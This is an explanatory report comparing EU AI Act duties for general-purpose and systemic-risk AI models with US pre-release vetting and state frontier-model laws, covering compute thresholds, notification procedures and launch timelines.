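# EU AI Act obligations and US pre-release vetting: where they overlap for frontier AI providers

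## The two regimes in outline

A company that develops a frontier AI model (one of the most capable models of its time) and offers it in both Europe and the United States deals with two sets of authorities. In the European Union, it falls under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, a binding law in force since 1 August 2024. In the United States, federal agencies examine some models before release under arrangements that companies enter voluntarily. The government has not published the most recent terms of these arrangements.

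The AI Act is a market law that sets the conditions on which AI may enter the EU's single market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe the Act's aim as promoting innovation and uptake while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The newest part of the US process, by contrast, comes out of cybersecurity and mainly examines whether a model could help someone break into computer systems. National security lies largely outside the AI Act, because Article 2(3) exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption does not cover a product on general sale, even if a defence ministry buys it.

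### Models and systems

Much of the AI Act depends on a distinction between models and systems. A model is the trained core of an AI product. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A large language model becomes a system once somebody adds the parts that let people use it, such as a user interface. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 is a model, while ChatGPT, the chatbot through which most people used it, is a system.

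A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A model that meets these criteria but can do only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, does not qualify. The provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also provide information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Open-source releases can be exempt from the documentation duties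 under certain conditions.

The Act's most capable class is general-purpose models with systemic risk, which get no such relief for being open source. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as amended in 2026, a model is presumed to have the capabilities for this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model by decision. Beyond the general duties, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists these risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, finished in 2025, to show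 that they meet these duties. Most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

The Act applies the label "high-risk" to AI systems, not to models. The label covers systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and credit assessment, and AI with a safety function in certain regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I). Providers of these systems must, among other things, manage risks and complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. A simple program that ranks job applicants is therefore usually high-risk, but a frontier model is not, even if it finds unknown flaws in software.

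### Who counts as a provider

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on the provider, the company that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing on the market means making the model or system available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free. Under recital 97, a company that builds its own model into its own product, such as a chatbot, and offers that product in the EU has generally placed the model on the market too, even if it doesn't sell the model separately.

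Companies in the same supply chain can be providers of different things. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, gives the example of a software firm that builds another company's model into a system for screening job applicants. The firm is a downstream provider and carries the provider duties for the resulting high-risk AI system. The developer remains the provider of the model and must give the firm the information it needs to comply. An employer that uses the finished product is a deployer, with a separate and shorter list of duties. Companies that modify someone else's model are a harder case. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* apply model-provider duties only to those that make significant modifications.

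Article 2(1) of the EU AI Act, in the consolidated text that Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces, covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company has its seat. A San Francisco developer that sells a Frankfurt bank access to its model supplies that model for use in the EU, so the Act binds it just as it would bind a developer in Paris. The Act also covers providers of AI systems outside the EU whenever people in the EU use the system's output. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies in scope. A model provider from outside the EU must normally also appoint an authorised representative, a person or company in the EU with a written mandate to carry out certain duties for it.

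Most of these duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point from the Act. As an exception, a provider must notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing a model in the systemic-risk class, so a frontier company's dealings with the EU may start well before release.

### The European dates

The Act's duties take effect in stages, and the EU changed the later stages through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first large group of duties for high-risk AI systems was due to apply.

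| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models, including models with systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
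| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex I (originally 2 August 2027) |

The legislators justified the postponement on the grounds that the technical standards and the national authorities that were to supervise the systems were not ready on time. They did not change the dates for general-purpose models. A frontier provider that releases a new model in December 2026 must therefore meet all the model duties, while its European customers have another year before their duties for recruitment tools or credit-scoring systems begin.

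Enforcement follows the same division between models and systems. The Commission alone enforces the duties on general-purpose models, through the AI Office. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the AI Office supervises, with some exceptions, those whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the provider of the underlying model. A frontier company that sells its own chatbot will therefore usually deal with the AI Office about both the model and the chatbot. The Office can request information and access to a model, require measures against risks, restrict a model or have it withdrawn, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and to use its formal powers only if those are not enough.

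### The American layers

The United States has several arrangements with different legal foundations rather than a single counterpart to the AI Act, and one model can come under all of them.

Some companies have testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI let NIST receive major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not include every frontier company and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

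President Trump added a channel for cyber capabilities on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for government access to "covered frontier models" before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified threshold. In November 2026, The Information reported that officials were still withholding details of the resulting framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

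The US government can compel AI providers through export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, October 2026).

At the state level, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to state authorities.

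No federal statute requires a company to obtain a licence before it releases a model. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service treated mandatory federal testing before release as something Congress might still establish, and pointed to one bill that would do so. Under section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409, nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

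That disclaimer limits only what officials can build on one section of the order. Section 5 preserves the authority departments already hold under other laws, including export controls. The government could therefore sign a voluntary order on 2 June and compel a withdrawal ten days later without contradicting the order's text. The Lawfare analysis calls the outcome a licensing system in practice. So although the order itself can fairly be called voluntary, the word is a poor description of the American side as a whole.

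### Four ways a duty and a step can relate

A provider facing both regimes needs to know, for each European duty, whether anything on the American side corresponds to it. ("Step" suits the American side better than "duty", since a company can often decline.) There are four possible relations between an EU duty and a US step:

- Shared work: one piece of work serves both sides. A provider's own tests of whether its model can carry out cyberattacks can support its EU risk assessment and also answer US agencies' questions about test results.
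- Repeated work: the provider must redo the same work in another form. It notifies the AI Office of a new model on the basis of training compute, then makes a separate approach to US agencies, which judge that model by its cyber capabilities.
- One-sided work: only one side asks for it. The EU requires a public summary of training content, and the federal pre-release process under Executive Order 14409 includes no equivalent.
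- Conflict: meeting one side's demand means failing the other's. This would happen if a US export order barred foreign access to a model while the AI Office was demanding access to evaluate it.

A company can handle duplicated work, and work that only one regime requires, by hiring people and allowing more time. This does not resolve a conflict between the regimes, because the company cannot satisfy both governments, and only the governments can remove the cause.

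The labels apply to particular pairs of tasks, so one subject can have several labels. In cyber testing, for example, the provider's own experiments may be shared work, but the classified American benchmark is a separate exercise. Secrecy rules may prevent the provider from including the benchmark result in a file for the AI Office. Nothing comparable stops the provider from showing its own European paperwork to an American agency, so work can be reusable in only one direction.

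How well a European document fits the American framework is also partly guesswork while the framework's text remains secret. The published order lists the agencies involved and what they were told to design, but not what forms they use, what evidence they accept from a company's own tests, or whether they would ask fewer questions of a company that had already prepared a file for EU regulators.

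## Which models fall under both regimes

The EU and the two states start from the amount of computation used to train a model, so a provider can apply most of their tests by arithmetic. The federal test under Executive Order 14409 depends on a model's cyber capabilities. The largest general models will probably meet all of these tests, but smaller or more specialised models can meet only one.

### The European compute threshold

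Article 51 places a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That is hard to establish directly, so the article adds the presumption at 10^25 floating-point operations. Under recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, this initial threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve, and capability benchmarks should supplement it. The Commission can make these changes, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25.

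For a large dense language model (one that uses all its parameters for every piece of text), the European Commission suggests a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of training tokens (the word fragments it learns from). The six is the sum of about two operations per parameter for each token when the text passes forward through the network, and about four more when training works backwards to adjust the parameters.

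Take an invented model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25

The model is over the European threshold. Its provider can check the figure against hardware records by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the average share of that speed the chips achieved. With 20,000 chips, a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 40% utilisation, the training would take about 26 days. The Commission accepts estimates within an error margin of 30%. The example stays above 10^25 even at the bottom of that range, whereas a model estimated at 1.2 × 10^25 could be on either side of the threshold.

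The formula covers only the main calculation. Providers must also count fine-tuning and other work that improves the model before release, including the generation of private synthetic data (training text that another model writes). In the example, if a model of the same size generated one trillion tokens, that would add roughly 4 × 10^23 operations, or 2%, even if the provider discarded most of the text. Safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one don't count. A small model can therefore be more capable than you would expect from its own total.

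### Notification, rebuttal and designation

*Article 52*, as amended in 2026, requires a provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Companies allocate computing resources before the main training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before that run starts. The notification must give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it.

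The provider can use the same notification to argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. It carries the burden of proof and has to offer evidence such as benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is still under way. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at that time and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold, so a model just above 10^25 has a better chance of leaving the class as leading models improve. A provider can't avoid the classification by promising to block dangerous requests. Its duties continue while the Commission decides.

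A general-purpose model below the threshold can still enter the systemic-risk class if the Commission designates it, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of experts that supports the AI Office. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the training compute among the designation criteria in Annex XIII. Six months after designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it, and may fine the provider.

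### Companies that modify a model

As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, a third is 6 × 10^24 operations, or training on another five trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 200 billion tokens of computer-security text would take 2.4 × 10^23 operations, just over 1% of the original compute. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original compute, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 operations.

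A modifier that crosses the threshold with a systemic-risk model takes on the obligations for such models and must send its own notification. Such cases are exceptional, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Further training by the original provider counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so it doesn't create a new model.

### The state thresholds

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to "frontier models". The statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines these as broadly trained, adaptable models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. That threshold is ten times the European one and well above the compute used to train the example model. The law covers a developer once it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. Heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework,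 apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenues, including those of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

New York's RAISE Act now has the same thresholds. The version first passed combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with one of $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She objected in a memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that the draft imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education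 (RAISE) Act* covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, with an exception for academic research at New York's universities.

A provider can therefore use one record of its training runs to calculate compute for the EU, California and New York. The totals may differ slightly because neither state law mentions synthetic data, though both count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), as the EU does.

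### The federal test

Section 3(a) of Executive Order 14409 bases the classified threshold for covered frontier models on a benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". Before deciding on a model, the director of the National Security Agency must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

The order sets no minimum for compute or revenue and doesn't require a model to be general-purpose, so on its face a small model with exceptional hacking skills could qualify. Nobody outside the process can say whether the classified threshold adds further conditions. In late July 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed the definition of a frontier model among the open questions. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final but did not disclose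 the testing metrics, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

Section 3(b)(i) envisages developers asking the government whether a model under development is covered. The published order sets no deadline for an answer and no procedure for contesting it, and under section 5(c) the order creates no right that a company could enforce in court. The unpublished framework may fill some of these gaps.

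### Three invented models

Three models, all on sale in the EU, California and New York, illustrate the differences. The first is a flagship general model with one trillion parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens, that is very good at breaking into computer systems. The second is the model from the compute example, which its developer built mainly for writing and translation and which has weak cyber skills. The third is a small specialised model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 5 trillion tokens. One version of it finds flaws in software, and the other designs proteins.

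| Model | Training compute | EU systemic-risk class | US covered frontier model | California and New York* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 2.4 × 10^26 | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Writing model | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | Probably not | No |
| Flaw-finder | 2.4 × 10^23 | No, if its skills are narrow | Possibly | No |
| Protein model | 2.4 × 10^23 | No | No, on the published criterion | No |

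*New York from 1 January 2027.

Only the flagship is likely to face every regime. The writing model carries the EU's heaviest model duties but probably falls under no American regime, because the European and American thresholds differ. With six times the compute, it would also fall under the state laws, but its federal status would still depend on its cyber skills. Its provider might persuade the Commission to remove it from the systemic-risk class if the leading models had moved far enough ahead. Weak cyber skills alone would not be enough, because the EU's systemic risks include much more than hacking.

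The flaw-finder is the reverse case, because the American benchmark could cover it but the Commission can't designate it as a systemic risk. It meets the Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models, since its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and the Commission counts computer code as text. But its range of tasks is too narrow for that category, however dangerous those tasks are.

A company might build a flaw-finder by fine-tuning an existing general model. Fine-tuning on the 200 billion tokens of security text in the earlier example would fall far short of triggering the EU's one-third rule, so the original developer would remain the model's only provider under EU law. The same fine-tuning could still push the model over the US cyber threshold.

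### The argument about ESM3

The protein model meets none of the tests in the table. A real example is ESM3, a family of models from EvolutionaryScale that takes part of a protein's sequence, structure or function and predicts the rest. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that the EU should classify ESM3 as a systemic-risk model but that the current rules do not.

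ESM3 could make four of the seven steps between intending a biological attack and carrying it out easier, including design and weaponisation, according to the paper's assessment. That assessment is based on the model's documentation, with no experiments, and the paper acknowledges that other researchers doubt today's biological tools add much to real-world risk.

The legal argument depends on the meaning of "general-purpose". The Act requires "significant generality" but doesn't define it. Recital 98 supports including ESM3, because it attributes generality to models with at least a billion parameters and a large training set, and the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. Recital 99 supports excluding it, because the recital's examples are models that produce text, audio, images or video. The Commission's guidelines also support excluding ESM3, because it generates proteins rather than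 language, images or video, and their examples of excluded models include those built to model "physical systems". ESM3 was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, so the presumption of systemic risk doesn't apply either.

Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the smallest, openly available version, a figure that looks wrong. With that version's 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, the 6 × P × D formula yields about 6.5 × 10^21, less than a hundredth of that. The higher figure would be plausible for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. The correction widens the gap, because the open version then falls below even the 10^23 mark for general-purpose models.

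It also weakens one of the paper's remedies, which is to drop the language requirement from the guidelines. The open version would still fall below the compute threshold, so the Commission would have to invoke its exception for models that are general despite this. Qureshi and colleagues consider designation under Article 51(1)(b) the easiest short-term fix, ideally together with new guidelines. Annex XIII supports this because it mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. But the Commission would first have to accept that breadth within a single science makes a model general-purpose, though its own guidelines suggest otherwise. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Amending the Act so that the Commission could designate specialised models directly would be more robust, but much slower.

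### Calculating one status and asking for the other

A provider can usually predict its EU status before training begins, because it decides how much compute to use. It has to ask to find out its federal status. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the classified criteria, and that the public can't comment on those criteria, although it normally can when federal agencies set standards.

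A provider's own cyber tests give it only a rough idea of whether the American test covers its model, since it doesn't know the threshold. A company near the frontier therefore has good reason to ask the US government about every major model, and to allow time before release for a late answer. Notifying the EU doesn't replace this request. A small firm with a specialised model for finding security flaws might never think to ask, and because the framework is voluntary, it wouldn't break any rule in the order by not asking. The American test could cover such a model, but only if someone brings it to the government's attention.

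The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capability, and a cyber benchmark more closely measures the danger that worries officials. But a benchmark makes it harder for developers to predict whether a model will be covered. California's legislators addressed that concern in SB 53, which requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify it.

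To learn their status, developers outside the United States would have to submit a commercial model to an American signals intelligence agency. Ropes & Gray warns that this may raise security and data-sovereignty concerns in their home countries.

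## Government access before release

Under the procedure that Executive Order 14409 outlines, a developer first asks whether its model is covered, then lets the government examine it and agrees with officials on who may use it early. The EU procedure is mainly paperwork. A provider notifies the Commission and sends it files about the model, but needs no approval to launch and doesn't routinely hand over the model. A company that wants to release in both markets on the same day has to fit both procedures into one launch plan.

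### The three steps in the order

Section 3(b) addresses agencies rather than companies. In it, the White House instructed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to design a voluntary framework through which developers "would be able to" do the following:

1. Ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
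3. Work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

The third step is meant to give defenders early access, so that a utility, for example, can use the model to find and repair flaws in its own systems before attackers can use the same model to exploit them. The order doesn't define "trusted partner", but an earlier section names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get help with such tools.

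Access under the second step is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order leaves the agencies to work out what these mean in practice, including whether officials receive the model's weights. This is the most sensitive point for a developer, because the weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) predicts that limits on access to weights will matter to many developers in deciding whether to take part. The Congressional Research Service adds that federal systems holding sensitive details of several models could attract attackers, and that participants may face more probing questions about architecture, training data and the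 results of adversarial testing.

The published text sets no passing standard and does not require the government to report its findings. Because of the order's disclaimer on licensing, the end of the 30 days has no legal effect of its own. A developer may release its model regardless of what officials think of it, unless they use some other power to block the release.

### When the 30 days end

The executive order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, as Latham & Watkins point out. Much of the coverage instead counts back from public release, including Forlini's (2026) *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* in Fortune and *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the lawyers Hayes, Jolson and colleagues. The government therefore gets the model at an earlier stage than those accounts suggest.

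The time between the start of government access and public release therefore has two parts:

T = G + P

G is the government's period, which lasts at most 30 days. P is the period when only the government and the trusted partners have the model, and the order does not limit how long P lasts.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 gives an idea of how long P can be, although it came before the framework was finished. In late June 2026, at the government's request, the company began a limited preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, as The National (2026) reported on 27 June. The public release followed on 9 July, which puts P at about two weeks. If the government had also had a full 30 days beforehand, T would have been about 44 days. OpenAI called the preview a short-term step and said it didn't want such rollouts to become a long-term solution.

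An earlier draft of the order would have made the process much longer. According to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, the draft gave the government 90 days but was otherwise almost identical to the signed version. With the same two-week preview, the total, T, would have been 104 days. Trump had planned to sign the draft on 21 May but rejected it after talking to David Sacks, his former AI adviser, according to a Politico report that LaCasse cites. The website Tech Jack Solutions calls the draft's 90-day review mandatory, whereas LaCasse describes it as voluntary. LaCasse's description fits better with the claim that little besides the number of days changed.

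### The CAISI agreements

Some companies were already giving the government early access under agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024, when the centre was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. All five agreements are voluntary and separate from the order, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

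The 2024 agreements give CAISI access to major new models before and after release. They don't depend on a classified cyber threshold, so a model that the NSA would not count as covered can still go to CAISI. CAISI can also examine a model again once customers are using it, which the order does not provide for.

A company with a CAISI agreement still has to find out whether its model is covered under the order. The NSA's director decides that, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role in designing the framework. The two processes may still be similar in practice. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. If so, a developer might submit a model once for both. But no published rule requires the NSA to accept CAISI's results, so a careful provider would plan to deal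 with each agency separately.

### What people have reported about the August framework

In early July, the Financial Times reported that the government and AI companies were discussing benchmarks, timelines and who should get access to new models in the United States and abroad (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Staff presented the finished framework to companies on 4 August. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller firms attended, according to Forlini. Two days later, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement.

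The most detailed public account is Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which relies on unnamed people briefed on the meetings. In that account, a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks." Officials from several offices take part in the review. During the 30 days, the model has to stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. The account doesn't make clear whether that environment belongs to the government or the developer, so it's also unclear whether the developer gives the government the weights.

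The closed-source condition doesn't appear in the order. If the report is right, a developer that publishes its weights avoids the federal procedure altogether, however good the model is at hacking. The flagship model from the previous section would then fall outside the American process but keep all its European duties, because the AI Act doesn't exempt open models with systemic risk. But *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies at the meeting they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

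Axios reported that officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release. This makes testing more useful, because later training and new safeguards can change what a model does, but it also makes the review harder to schedule. A developer could continue training while officials review an early version, but a nearly finished model needs little further work, so the review is more likely to delay its release.

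A more basic problem for smaller developers is that they can't read the terms before deciding whether to take part. Only companies in the process get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, objects to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In August, a group of senators asked the administration for its standards for limiting access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

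The government has good reason to keep the benchmark secret, because a developer that knew the test could train a model to score just below the threshold. That reason doesn't justify also withholding the application procedure, the confidentiality terms or the criteria for trusted partners. An attacker would learn little from them, but a company needs to know them to decide whether to hand over its most valuable product.

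### The lawsuit over the text

The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) on 7 August. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) presents the group's case that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The order's text doesn't give officials the power to choose which companies can release products. The charge about customers is stronger, since the order does provide for officials to help choose the early users.

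The parties reached an agreement in September about what the government would look for, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal:

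| Withheld records | Pages | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May |
| 28 messages to AI labs naming cleared trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September |

The framework that companies are supposed to follow is seven pages long. The messages show that officials were clearing partners by name from late June, five weeks before the framework was finished and at about the time of OpenAI's limited preview. The government justified withholding the messages by saying that the partners came from confidential customer lists submitted by the labs. This suggests that a developer proposes some of its own customers and officials decide which of them get access first. A company that wants early access probably has to go through the developer. Outsiders still don't know the criteria, and The Information's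 *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes widespread uncertainty about the programme.

To withhold the framework itself, the government relied partly on FOIA's national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information. This seems inconsistent with a White House official's explanation for the secrecy, given to Axios on 3 August, that the government doesn't have to broadcast something just because it is unclassified. Perhaps only parts of the document are classified, or the government classified it later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions as of early November.

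### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump signed a separate accord at the White House with the leaders of six companies: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Microsoft, which has a CAISI agreement, didn't sign, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

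In the accord, which is under 400 words long, the companies promise "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). They also promise to ensure that their AI tools don't hack into systems "in unintended ways" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). None of these accounts mentions government access to models or a deadline tied to a release, so the accord won't delay a launch unless a company decides to wait for its auditor.

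Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no stated mechanism for holding a company liable, and Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework", AFP reported. The accord's final paragraph raises the possibility of turning the steps into law. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, which could add another step before release.

### The European filings

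The AI Act itself sets only one pre-launch deadline in days, the two-week limit for notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model. The other pre-launch deadlines come from the Code of Practice and apply to providers that have signed its safety chapter. A provider that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it meets the Act's obligations.

A signatory's Safety and Security Framework sets out how it assesses and limits systemic risks. The signatory must confirm the Framework within four weeks after the notification and at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. The AI Office gets a copy within five business days after the signatory confirms it. One Framework can cover several models, so a company that has released a systemic-risk model before will usually have one already and need only keep it up to date.

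A provider must give the AI Office the Model Report, its file on the particular model, by the time it places the model on the market. The Code permits a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith. A provider that delays must immediately send an interim report explaining why it is going ahead with the release and describing any important changes in the risks.

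The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, or even read it, before the launch. By contrast, a company can't sell a new medicine in the EU without prior authorisation. The Office can demand access to a model to enforce the Act, but this isn't a routine step before release. The Commission encourages informal contact during training so that problems come up before the launch date.

A new version of a model doesn't require a new notification to the Commission, but if a deliberate change makes an updated Model Report necessary, the provider must finish the update and the risk assessment behind it before making the changed model available. The published US order has no rule on updates, so a company that improves its model every few weeks can't tell from the order whether each version starts another 30 days.

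### One launch in both markets

The timeline below is for the flagship from the previous section, a closed-weights model with strong hacking capabilities. Its provider has signed the Code, has a CAISI agreement and takes part in the US voluntary framework. The provider notifies the Commission on the day training starts, 180 days before launch, and gives trusted partners the model two weeks before everyone else. Day 0 is general release in both markets. The dates for the start of training, the question to the NSA and the partner preview are assumptions. The other dates follow from the order or the Code if the government uses its full 30 days.

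| Day | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| −180 | | Provider notifies the Commission |
| −152 | | Last day to confirm the Framework; copy to the AI Office within five business days |
| −75 | Provider asks whether the model is covered; the order sets no deadline for the answer | Risk assessment continues |
| −44 | Government access begins | Provider runs final tests and drafts the Model Report |
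| −14 | Government's 30 days end; trusted partners receive the model | Model Report already due if this counts as placing on the EU market |
| 0 | General release | Model Report or interim report due; provider publishes the training-content summary |
| +21 | CAISI can continue testing | Last day for the full Model Report if the provider used the delay (15 business days, without holidays) |

The early European steps take staff time but don't delay the launch, because they happen while the model is still in training. The provider can do most of the later work, including completing its own tests and writing the Model Report, while officials examine the nearly finished model. If the tests and report take less than 44 days, the EU filings don't delay the release.

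The US review is more likely than the AI Act to delay a European launch. The AI Act would allow the provider to release the model in Europe on day −44 if its European documents were ready, and the order doesn't forbid that either. But attackers could then use the model too, and American defenders would lose their head start. A company that takes part in the US process therefore has to hold the model back everywhere. In this example, European customers wait about six weeks for a review that EU law doesn't require. Hayes and colleagues warn that such delays could hurt businesses that compete by adopting new capabilities early. European businesses may also have less chance of avoiding the wait, since the published order doesn't specify whether foreign organisations can become trusted partners. In August it was unclear whether even foreign governments would qualify, and the EU declined to comment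 to Axios.

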